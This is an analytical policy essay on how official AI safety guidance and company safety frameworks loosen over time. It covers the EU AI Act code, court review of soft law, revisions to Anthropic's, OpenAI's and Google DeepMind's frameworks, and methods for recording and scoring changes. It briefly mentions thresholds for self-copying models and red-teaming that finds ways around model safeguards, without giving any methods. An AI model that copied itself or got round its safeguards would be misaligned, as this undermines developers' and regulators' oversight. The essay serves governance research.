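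The result is a set of priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A checklist can make a vague duty stricter, because a company has to answer each item instead of just asserting that it has allocated responsibility. Priorities are more likely to loosen a duty, because a company with limited time will do what is at the top of the list and may assume the regulator doesn't mind waiting for the rest. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and covers the other two measures in less depth, including Measure 8.3, which includes whistleblowing.

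None of this shows that interpretation has permanently loosened the EU code. The clearest easing was the AI Office's early leniency toward signatories that had not yet implemented everything, and the information requests suggest that this has been ending. The position on marginal-risk clauses could loosen or tighten the code. The copyright reading, the reporting tools and the extra questions under Article 55 maintain or strengthen companies' obligations. But enforcement is only four months old, and the public record covers what the AI Office announced far better than what it told individual companies. Requiring the office to publish what it tells companies would make the question easier to settle.

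### When a court will review guidance

If an interpretation loosened the code, the direct way to challenge it in court would be to ask the EU courts to annul it as an act of an EU institution, but the treaties exclude recommendations and opinions from annulment.

Belgium challenged a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting consumers who gamble online, arguing that the Commission had no power to issue it and that it would have real effects on national gambling policy. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because an act called a recommendation can be annulled only if its content shows that it is in fact meant to bind, and this one was not. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, had urged it to take more account of how soft law works in practice, since governments and companies often follow recommendations even when they are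 not required to.

Guidance can also be challenged indirectly. A national court hearing a dispute can ask the Court of Justice whether an EU act is valid, even if the act is not binding. In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), the European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products, and the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would apply them. The French Banking Federation (FBF) challenged that announcement in a French court, arguing that the European authority had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice held that nobody could ask it directly to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding, but that it could review their validity at the French court's request. It upheld them.

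The chemicals case reached the Court in much the same way, except that the French court asked what the law meant rather than whether the guidance was valid. In both cases, a national authority had published a document that a trade association could challenge. The EU code is unlikely to produce many such documents, since national authorities do not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. An answer given in the taskforce would be especially hard to challenge, because it is not addressed to the public and the AI Office could say, with some justification, that it was only explaining its view.

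Revised guidance is no easier to challenge under American law. Federal agencies can issue interpretive rules and policy statements without public consultation, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court confirmed that they can reverse an interpretation the same way. Courts generally review only "final agency action", which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. NIST's voluntary AI guidance would probably fail the second part of that test, because companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Even if a court agreed to hear the case, it would have little basis for finding a new edition too weak, because there is usually no statutory duty to compare it with.

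Since *Loper Bright* (2024), American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This helps anyone who can get a case before a judge, whether they think the agency's reading is too strict or too lax, but the two groups are not equally able to do so.

Nina Mendelson, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2007 article, *Regulatory Beneficiaries and Informal Agency Policymaking*, that companies can challenge an agency's guidance more easily than the people whom the rules protect. A company that considers guidance too strict can ignore it, wait for the agency to act, and argue in its defence that the law requires less. It may also have enough contact with the agency to get the guidance changed without going to court. The people whom a rule protects have neither advantage. If guidance is too lax, the agency does not act against the company, so there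 is no enforcement case in which to object. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. When an agency uses guidance instead of a formal rule, these people also lose the right to comment on a draft, which may have been their only real chance to object.

The AI Act has a similar imbalance. Suppose the AI Office decided that two outside evaluators were enough, then fined a company that had used one. The company could challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel or reduce it, and argue that the law does not require two. A charity that thought the right number was five would have no fine to contest. It could use the AI Office's complaint tool, but the office would not have to change its reading in response. To challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else, the charity would normally have to show that the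 decision concerned it directly and individually, a test that public interest groups rarely meet.

Someone harmed by a model could sue the developer in a national court, which could then ask the Court of Justice what the Act requires. But the victim would have to trace the harm to the model and be able to afford the case. The process is also slow. In the chemicals dispute, the judgment came more than four years after the French notice, enough time for the AI Office to review the EU code twice.

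## How companies' own safety frameworks feed back into official guidance

Guidance that measures companies against industry practice can loosen without a new edition, a new interpretation or a court ruling. The EU code requires signatories to keep their safety frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and AI companies do much of the work that determines the state of the art. If several of them drop a safety test, a signatory can argue that the code no longer requires it.

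The loop starts with companies influencing the rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the third draft of the EU code with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This evidence helps drafters because it is hard for a company to call a measure unworkable when five others say they do something similar. If those five stopped, the same comparison would help the company argue that the measure is unworkable.

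### Legal endogeneity

The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this kind of loop "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates partly shape its content. Edelman developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail about what employers had to do to comply. Employers adopted written policies, grievance procedures and special offices, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Judges at first only mentioned these arrangements, then treated them as relevant evidence. Eventually some judges inferred from them that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the arrangements worked.

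In 2011 Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' arrangements more often over time. Deference was most likely when the workers had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

Growing deference would do little harm if the arrangements worked, but only some did. A 2006 study of 708 private workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management, while making particular people responsible for the result did more. A court that accepted common practice as compliance would have accepted both measures.

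Like those judges, AI regulators can easily see whether a company has a framework, a responsible officer and a testing team, but they cannot easily tell whether its model is safe. Edelman's process doesn't require anyone to intend a weaker law, so it explains drift better than it explains capture.

### What "at least state-of-the-art" requires

If companies weakened their safety practices, how far the EU code's demands would fall depends on what "state of the art" means. The safety chapter's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. It defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".

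Suppose five developers give outside evaluators 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 weeks to test a new model, and a study has shown that 10 weeks of testing finds dangers that 8 weeks miss. The table shows how many weeks a company would need to offer under three readings of the standard.

| What the developers do | Strictest current practice | Middle company's practice | Best method that research supports |
|---|---|---|---|
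| Keep to 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 weeks | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Only the leader cuts back, to 8 weeks | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| All five cut back by 2 weeks | 8 | 4 | 10 |

One company can lower a standard based on the strictest current practice, while it takes several to lower one based on typical practice. A standard based on research does not fall, because a study's result remains true even after everyone stops acting on it. The glossary's reference to research supports the research-based reading, so a critic could cite a practice that companies have abandoned. The companies could answer that the forefront of "governance" and "technology" must include some sense of what is practical.

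The code requires frameworks, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be at least state-of-the-art, but safety mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous requests, only have to be "appropriate". The glossary lets a company meet this lower standard by following best practice, provided the measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose. Companies' shared habits therefore influence these mitigations most directly.

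Some duties do not depend on what other companies do. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for the four mandatory risks. When they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, they must allow a safety margin for errors in their assessment. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. If the AI Office asks, signatories must justify their choice of a best-practice or state-of-the-art method.

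The security rules also compare models with the rest of the industry. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. But it also means that one developer can remove the security duty for many of its competitors' models by releasing a powerful model for download.

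### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. It has issued eight more versions, five of them between February and July 2026. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

The table classifies the main changes listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by how they affected the company's earlier promises. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards against risks such as people using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

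| Date | Earlier requirement | New requirement | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluation after three months of improvements to a model | Six months | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Loosened |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt at a set level | More tests and faster preparation | That level of ability did not need ASL-3 | Loosened |
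| October 2024 | Specified tests, with a sixfold buffer before a threshold | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Tests date quickly, and the science could not support a precise buffer | Mixed |
| October 2024 | No threshold for AI research ability | A new threshold | Such ability could outpace safety work | Tightened |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Thresholds do not group into neat levels | Loosened |
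| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft | Loosened |
| February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors do | Company plans, plus industry recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone | A pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead | Loosened |
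| February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | Public risk reports every three to six months | To explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together | Tightened |
| April 2026 | No power for Anthropic's oversight trust to request outside reviews | The trust can request them and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
| July 2026 | Staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Loosened |

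Anthropic made the October 2024 changes after reviewing its first year under the policy and finding four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between evaluations. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new version dropped the buffer. Anthropic disclosed these shortfalls voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a delay of three days. But a company that relaxes each rule it finds hard to meet will seldom break its own policy. If regulators then use that policy as evidence of the state of the art, the relaxed rules become part of the official standard.

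The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3. Anthropic's reasoning about insiders may be right, but the changelog mentions no test or incident behind it. The timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the old standard may have contributed to the change.

The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced much of this with a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". The company does promise to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

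A goal can produce results even if a company has not firmly committed to it. Anthropic aimed to have an internal method by January 2027 that was as good at finding ways around its safeguards as the participants in its public bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

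### A threshold that took three attempts to define

Anthropic also repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Part of the February 2026 wording could have meant either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace at which AI improves. In April the company chose the second meaning. That threshold is harder to reach because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

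In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend could be a reason to expect more of the same. Still, both revisions resolved an unclear case in favour of the less demanding reading. The definition matters in practice because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model.

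The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic declared after the review that it had met the threshold.

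On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The narrower definition may have delayed the decision but did not prevent it. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had become more cautious without changing the text of its policy, so a regulator who looked only at written frameworks would have missed the change.

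### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

| Company and date | Earlier requirement | New requirement | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk | Deal with it through usage policies and rules for model behaviour | Other policies suit it better | Loosened |
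| OpenAI, April 2025 | Four risk levels, with no release above "medium" after safeguards | Two levels: "high" needs safeguards before release, "critical" also during development | A simpler system | Mostly clarified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for riskier competitors | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to them | The risk landscape may change | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | General levels of protection | A recommended security level for each dangerous capability, and a fuller process for judging safeguards | Some capabilities need more protection than others | Tightened |
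| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A new threshold | Models could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety review before external launch | The same review for large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Internal use can also be dangerous | Tightened |

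Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had also narrowed an earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions trained further for a particular purpose. The company's list of revisions left out this change.

The EU code did not follow every change in companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while the code was still in draft, but the drafters kept manipulation as one of the four mandatory risks in July. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework two months later. The final code also requires companies' security goals to cover insiders, although Anthropic had just excluded the most sophisticated insiders from ASL-3.

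So the drafters did not follow either company's retreat, but both requirements were already in the draft and only had to be left there. The AI Office will face a harder test at the code's first review, due by mid-2027, when companies can cite two more years of changes to their frameworks.

### What happens when a competitor is less careful

Most of these frameworks now take competitors' behaviour into account. The justification is marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, a second company may protect few people by refusing the same help.

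The exception that lets Anthropic loosen its safety policy has grown with each major version. The 2023 version allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. By 2026 the same reasoning had become the main justification for rewriting the policy.

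Version 3.4 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

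None of these commitments applies when Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably when waiting would put it at the greatest disadvantage. The company says it would strongly consider a pause even then. If it goes ahead and relies heavily on marginal risk as its justification, its board and oversight trust must approve the risk report, which must compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of competitors.

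Under its clause, OpenAI would adjust its safeguards only after confirming that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 version, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

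Each company's reasoning may be sound even if the combined result is bad. Suppose a careless developer's model gives useful help to 1,000 would-be attackers. Four competitors relax their safeguards in response, and each one's model helps another 50 people the first had not helped. Each company can truthfully say it added 5%, but together they added 20%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to would stop companies from undercutting one another indefinitely, but the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

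Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but Google DeepMind's additions to its framework in 2025 show that frameworks do not all move in one direction.

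The AI Office says companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, which should limit the clauses' effect in Europe. But outsiders may not be able to tell from a company's public framework what it has committed to in the EU. Anthropic, for example, says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. It could therefore loosen its public framework without changing its EU commitments, or loosen its EU commitments without changing the public framework.

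### What outside assessors found

In July 2025 SaferAI rated five companies on how well they identified, analysed and reduced risks and organised responsibility for them. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Later that year SaferAI's researchers published an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

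The researchers also calculated that a company could score 52% if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice in use at any of the 12 companies. A rule requiring every company to do this would be a large improvement by SaferAI's standards, but companies would still miss nearly half of the marks. The 52% would also fall if the only company with a good practice abandoned it.

These scores have limits. SaferAI graded documents, so a careful company with a vague framework could score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. Practices that suit a nuclear plant may also suit AI badly, particularly numerical risk limits, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded companies' conduct as well as their policies, and the grades were similarly low. The highest was a C+, for Anthropic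 and OpenAI.

In 2026 METR had far more access than either group. It reviewed a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a great deal of other unpublished data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence they cannot see.

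### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

Small steps could also add up through the EU code's lighter treatment of some models. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk, the company can skip the outside evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update of its safety report.

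To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

A similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one once it has gone through the company's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its safety report. This is a problem because the code does not require companies to compare later models with the first one in the chain.

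Suppose a reference model completes 20% of a set of 200 dangerous tasks, and each new release raises the success rate by a twentieth of its previous value. The second model completes 21%. Two equally capable models would often differ by about four percentage points on such a test by chance, so nobody could tell from the results that the second model had improved. After ten releases the rate is about 33%, and after 15 it is about 42%, more than double the original. A company that spread the improvement over 15 releases might never need the outside evaluation that a single release with the same improvement would require.

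Several conditions make this harder. The company must repeat its internal assessment for each model and compare the result with its own risk tiers, which do not depend on the reference model. If it had set a tier at 40%, the fifteenth release would cross it, even if the last step was small. The company must also allow a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for measurement error and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria. The office could then ask for a comparison with the first model.

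The company must also know the reference model thoroughly, so in practice it usually has to use one of its own. A developer therefore cannot normally excuse a new model by pointing to a competitor's riskier one. Flagship models also often improve too much between releases to qualify, so the danger lies mainly in frequent minor updates.

The chain is less secure at its start and end. Any model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, a company relying on it has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped. In a long chain, several such periods might pass before the problem reaches the latest model.

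### The case for correcting early promises

Developers defend many of their revisions by saying they wrote the first frameworks before anyone had tried to follow one. Anthropic says it set its original threshold for self-copying models to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threat. It later concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Keeping the threshold would have diverted effort from more serious dangers. The sixfold buffer had a similar problem, because evaluators had no reliable way to measure it.

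Karnofsky (2026) makes a broader case against "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. One original aim was to create a "forcing function": a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would hurry to build them. GovAI, which has no such tie to the decision, also concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

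If critics treated every correction as a betrayal, companies would have good reason to avoid specific promises. But a deadline forces a company to act only if it expects to meet that deadline. If employees learn that management will revise a requirement when it becomes expensive, they have less reason to prepare for it.

Some of the revisions look more like learning than others. Anthropic changed the self-copying threshold because it had come to understand the threat better. The February 2026 rewrite rested on a prediction. Anthropic feared that one developer would pause while less careful ones went ahead, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Developers already knew in 2023 that they had competitors, but they could not have known that more than two years later the United States would still have no federal law binding all of them to the same safeguards.

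Anthropic's tighter requirements since 2026 are mostly about reporting and review, whereas the promise it gave up was about when it would stop. Better reports are valuable, and METR could not have questioned Anthropic's judgement about its July models without one. But if the AI Office came to accept a thorough risk report as the state of the art in safety, it would repeat the mistake Edelman found judges making when they took a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had treated its workers fairly.

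## Recording and measuring every change

Anthropic publishes a changelog for its safety policy, a dated list of what it changed and why, so anyone can trace the policy through its nine versions. Readers of the EPA's chemical testing rules often had no such record.

Better records let outsiders notice that a requirement is being loosened while there is still time to object, although the records alone cannot prevent the change. The table lists five records that the drafters of AI guidance could publish.

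| Record | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-up text | Small edits between editions, such as "shall" becoming "should" | New interpretations of the same words, and influence on the first draft |
| Reason for each change | Concessions that follow no new evidence | Pressure behind a reason that is also true |
| Log of contacts with industry | Unequal access to the drafters | What people said, and lobbying of anyone outside the log |
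| Who proposed which wording | Text that came from a company, and requests that drafters refused | Concessions that drafters made because they expected a company not to sign |
| Comparison with a fixed baseline | Many small changes that add up | Weaknesses that were already in the first version |

None of these records would have caught the German banks, which reported lower risks under a rule whose wording stayed the same.

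### Marked-up texts and reasons

Legislatures routinely publish marked-up texts. California legislators amended the AI safety bill SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, before the governor vetoed it, and anyone can compare the versions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) side by side. When the European Commission announced the third draft of the EU code, it described "a more streamlined structure with refined commitments and measures", which could mean the text had become stricter or looser. The law firm Freshfields was more specific about the final text, saying that the transparency chapter had become less prescriptive and the copyright chapter firmer.

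A changelog lists only what its author chose to include. OpenAI's 2025 framework came with a list of revisions, but Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers that the list was incomplete. Software that compares two texts will mark every difference, but when drafters reorganise a document, it marks almost everything as new. Drafters can solve this by adding a table that matches each old clause to its replacement and lists the clauses that have none.

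A recorded reason for a change is useful if someone can check it. For example, a record might say, "We extended the deadline from one day to four because three developers showed us in March that the test takes three days." This gives the evidence and its date, so a reader can check whether the evidence is new and whether anyone else has timed the test. A reason such as "to simplify the text" gives no evidence to check.

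### Changelogs that the law already requires

The EU code requires signatories to add a changelog to every update of their safety framework, with a version number, a date and a description of "how and why" they changed it. They must do the same when they update a model's safety report. The AI Office receives both documents, but companies have to publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

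California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (statute text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York has copied the rule (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted a law modelled on both in July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

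The California rule has several gaps. Its 30-day window lets a company start applying a change before publishing it. In 2024, Anthropic had made a stricter promise, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, to update the public version before any change took effect. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to mark its changes or keep the old version online. And because the rule covers only "material" changes, a company that compares each edit only with the version before it could drift through 20 edits that are each too small to report.

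A vague framework also gives a company little to report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main questions California still has to settle. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons. If Gallagher's description is right, the voluntary policy is outside the rule on modifications, and Anthropic had no legal duty to justify the change.

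None of these duties applies to the bodies that write official guidance. The AI Office could issue a new edition of the code, or replace an answer in its FAQ, without listing the differences. The experts who drafted the safety chapter asked the Commission to set up an updating mechanism. Their proposal, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, included a regular schedule, input from stakeholders and rare emergency updates, but no public record of edits. California does slightly better. Its Department of Technology must report to the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Changing those definitions requires a bill, which comes with a marked-up text.

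A guidance body could easily record its changes and the reasons for them, as it requires companies to do. ECHA's chemicals guidance already has a version history that gives reasons for changes. The AI Office's record should also cover templates, published answers and its positions in the Signatory Taskforce, because the Office can change what the code requires through any of these.

### What American contact logs recorded

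Since 1993, US Executive Order 12866 has required a contact log from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important federal rules before agencies issue them. OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* commits it to disclosing the subject, date and participants of its meetings with outsiders about a rule under review.

In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stricter regulation, used the log to measure access. It counted 1,080 meetings over about ten years, in which industry representatives made up 65% of the outside participants and public interest groups 12%. This is partly because outside parties have to request these meetings (OIRA, 2023), so the office mostly hears from people who know about a rule and can afford to send someone. Logging the meetings makes the imbalance public but does not correct it.

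Compliance has been uneven. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, examined the records on OIRA's website and concluded that the office did not seem to be following its own disclosure policy. The executive order also requires agencies to identify the changes they made at OIRA's suggestion. This requirement is the closest American example of recording who proposed which wording. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found complete public documentation for only about a quarter of the 122 regulatory actions it checked.

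POGO, another watchdog, complained that officials got around the duty by applying it only to "formal" review, although the order makes no such distinction. Changes that OIRA suggested in earlier, informal talks could then go unrecorded. Even with full compliance, if a company persuaded OIRA to suggest a change, the agency would only have to name OIRA as the source.

The FCC makes lobbyists do most of the recording. In most rulemakings, anyone who argues a case to its decision-makers in person must file a summary that names the people present, normally within two business days. Until 2011, the summary had to cover only new data and arguments, so a company that repeated its written comments could hold many meetings without filing anything. The FCC closed that gap, but lobbyists still write the summaries of their own meetings.

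A log can also miss the most important advantage, which is advance notice. In 2007 the GAO found that some companies and groups knew which FCC rules were coming up for a vote well before the public did. The FCC bars most lobbying once it has published the agenda for a vote, so everyone else found out too late to respond. A log would show when these groups met with the FCC, but not that they had been tipped off about the vote.

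Researchers have learned a good deal from these records about who gets access. The records do not show whether publicity made officials more resistant to pressure, because nobody can observe the same rulemaking with and without a log.

For the EU code, a useful log would start when the AI Office begins planning a new edition, because early contacts can shape the first draft. It would cover contacts with the consultants who summarise comments as well as with the drafters. Each entry would give the clause, the wording requested, and whether the drafters accepted it. Such a log could have shown whether Google and Microsoft's request to make discrimination an optional risk reached the drafters.

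### A method for scoring stringency

A marked-up text shows every edit but not whether the edits add up to a weaker rule. A researcher can estimate that by having two people score the texts without knowing which came first:

1. Remove all dates and version numbers, put the texts in pairs, and label the two texts in each pair A and B at random.
2. Ask two coders, working separately, to compare each clause on scope, strength of duty, proof, checking and timing. They give +1 if B demands more than A, 0 if it demands the same, and −1 if it demands less.
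3. Reverse the signs wherever B was the older text, and report how often the coders agreed.
4. Add up the scores of each version against the first.

If every pair included the first version, the coders would soon recognise it. The researcher should therefore also include pairs of later versions. Four versions make six possible pairs, and each version appears in three of them.

Suppose that under the first version of a code, a developer must have two outside evaluators test every new model before release, the results must demonstrate acceptable risk, and the developer must send the regulator a summary. The table shows how three revisions change this invented clause, with scores against the first version in brackets.

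| | First version | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every new model | Only models substantially more capable than the last (−1) | Same as revision 1 (−1) | Same as revision 1 (−1) |
| Strength of duty | "Must have" the model tested | Unchanged (0) | "Must make reasonable efforts" (−1) | "Must make best efforts" (−1) |
| Proof | Results "demonstrate" acceptable risk | Unchanged (0) | Results "indicate" acceptable risk (−1) | Same as revision 2 (−1) |
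| Checking | Developer sends a summary | Evaluators send full reports to the regulator (+1) | Same as revision 1 (+1) | Same as revision 1 (+1) |
| Timing | Before release | Unchanged (0) | Unchanged (0) | Within 30 days after release (−1) |
| **Total against first version** | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| **Total against previous version** | – | 0 | −2 | 0 |

After revision 3, the clause is weaker than the first version in four ways out of five. Someone who looked only at that revision would see a firmer duty and a later deadline, and might call it balanced. The scores for the separate steps add up to only −2, because moving from "reasonable" to "best" efforts earns a full point even though the duty is still weaker than "must". A lawyer could object that many American courts treat "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" as equivalent. That would change the score for the last step but not the score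 for the direct comparison with the first version.

Suppose the second coder thinks "indicate" requires as much as "demonstrate" and gives proof a 0 in revisions 2 and 3. The coders then agree on 13 of 15 scores, or 87%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement that could be due to chance. The first coder gave −1 eight times, 0 four times and +1 three times; the second gave −1 six times, 0 six times and +1 three times. They would agree by chance on (8×6 + 4×6 + 3×3) ÷ 15² = 36% of scores. Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 0.79. This is above the benchmark of 0.75 in the study of EPA air pollution rules, though 15 scores are too few for much confidence. The researcher should publish both coders' totals for revision 3 (−3 and −2) rather than ask them to agree on one.

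The method's most obvious weakness is that it weights all five scores equally. Revision 1 scores 0 because better reports cancel out the narrower scope. If a developer releases ten models a year and only one now needs testing, a fuller report on that one hardly makes up for exempting the other nine. Counting scope three times would give revision 1 a total of −2. No set of weights is correct, so researchers should choose theirs before they see the scores, publish the five scores separately, and report whether different weights would change the total's direction.

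The three-point scale also can't go below −1, so it misses any further weakening after that. If a fourth revision extended the 30 days to 90, timing would still score −1 against the first version, and the total would stay the same. Comparing the revision with the previous version would show the change, so a researcher needs both comparisons.

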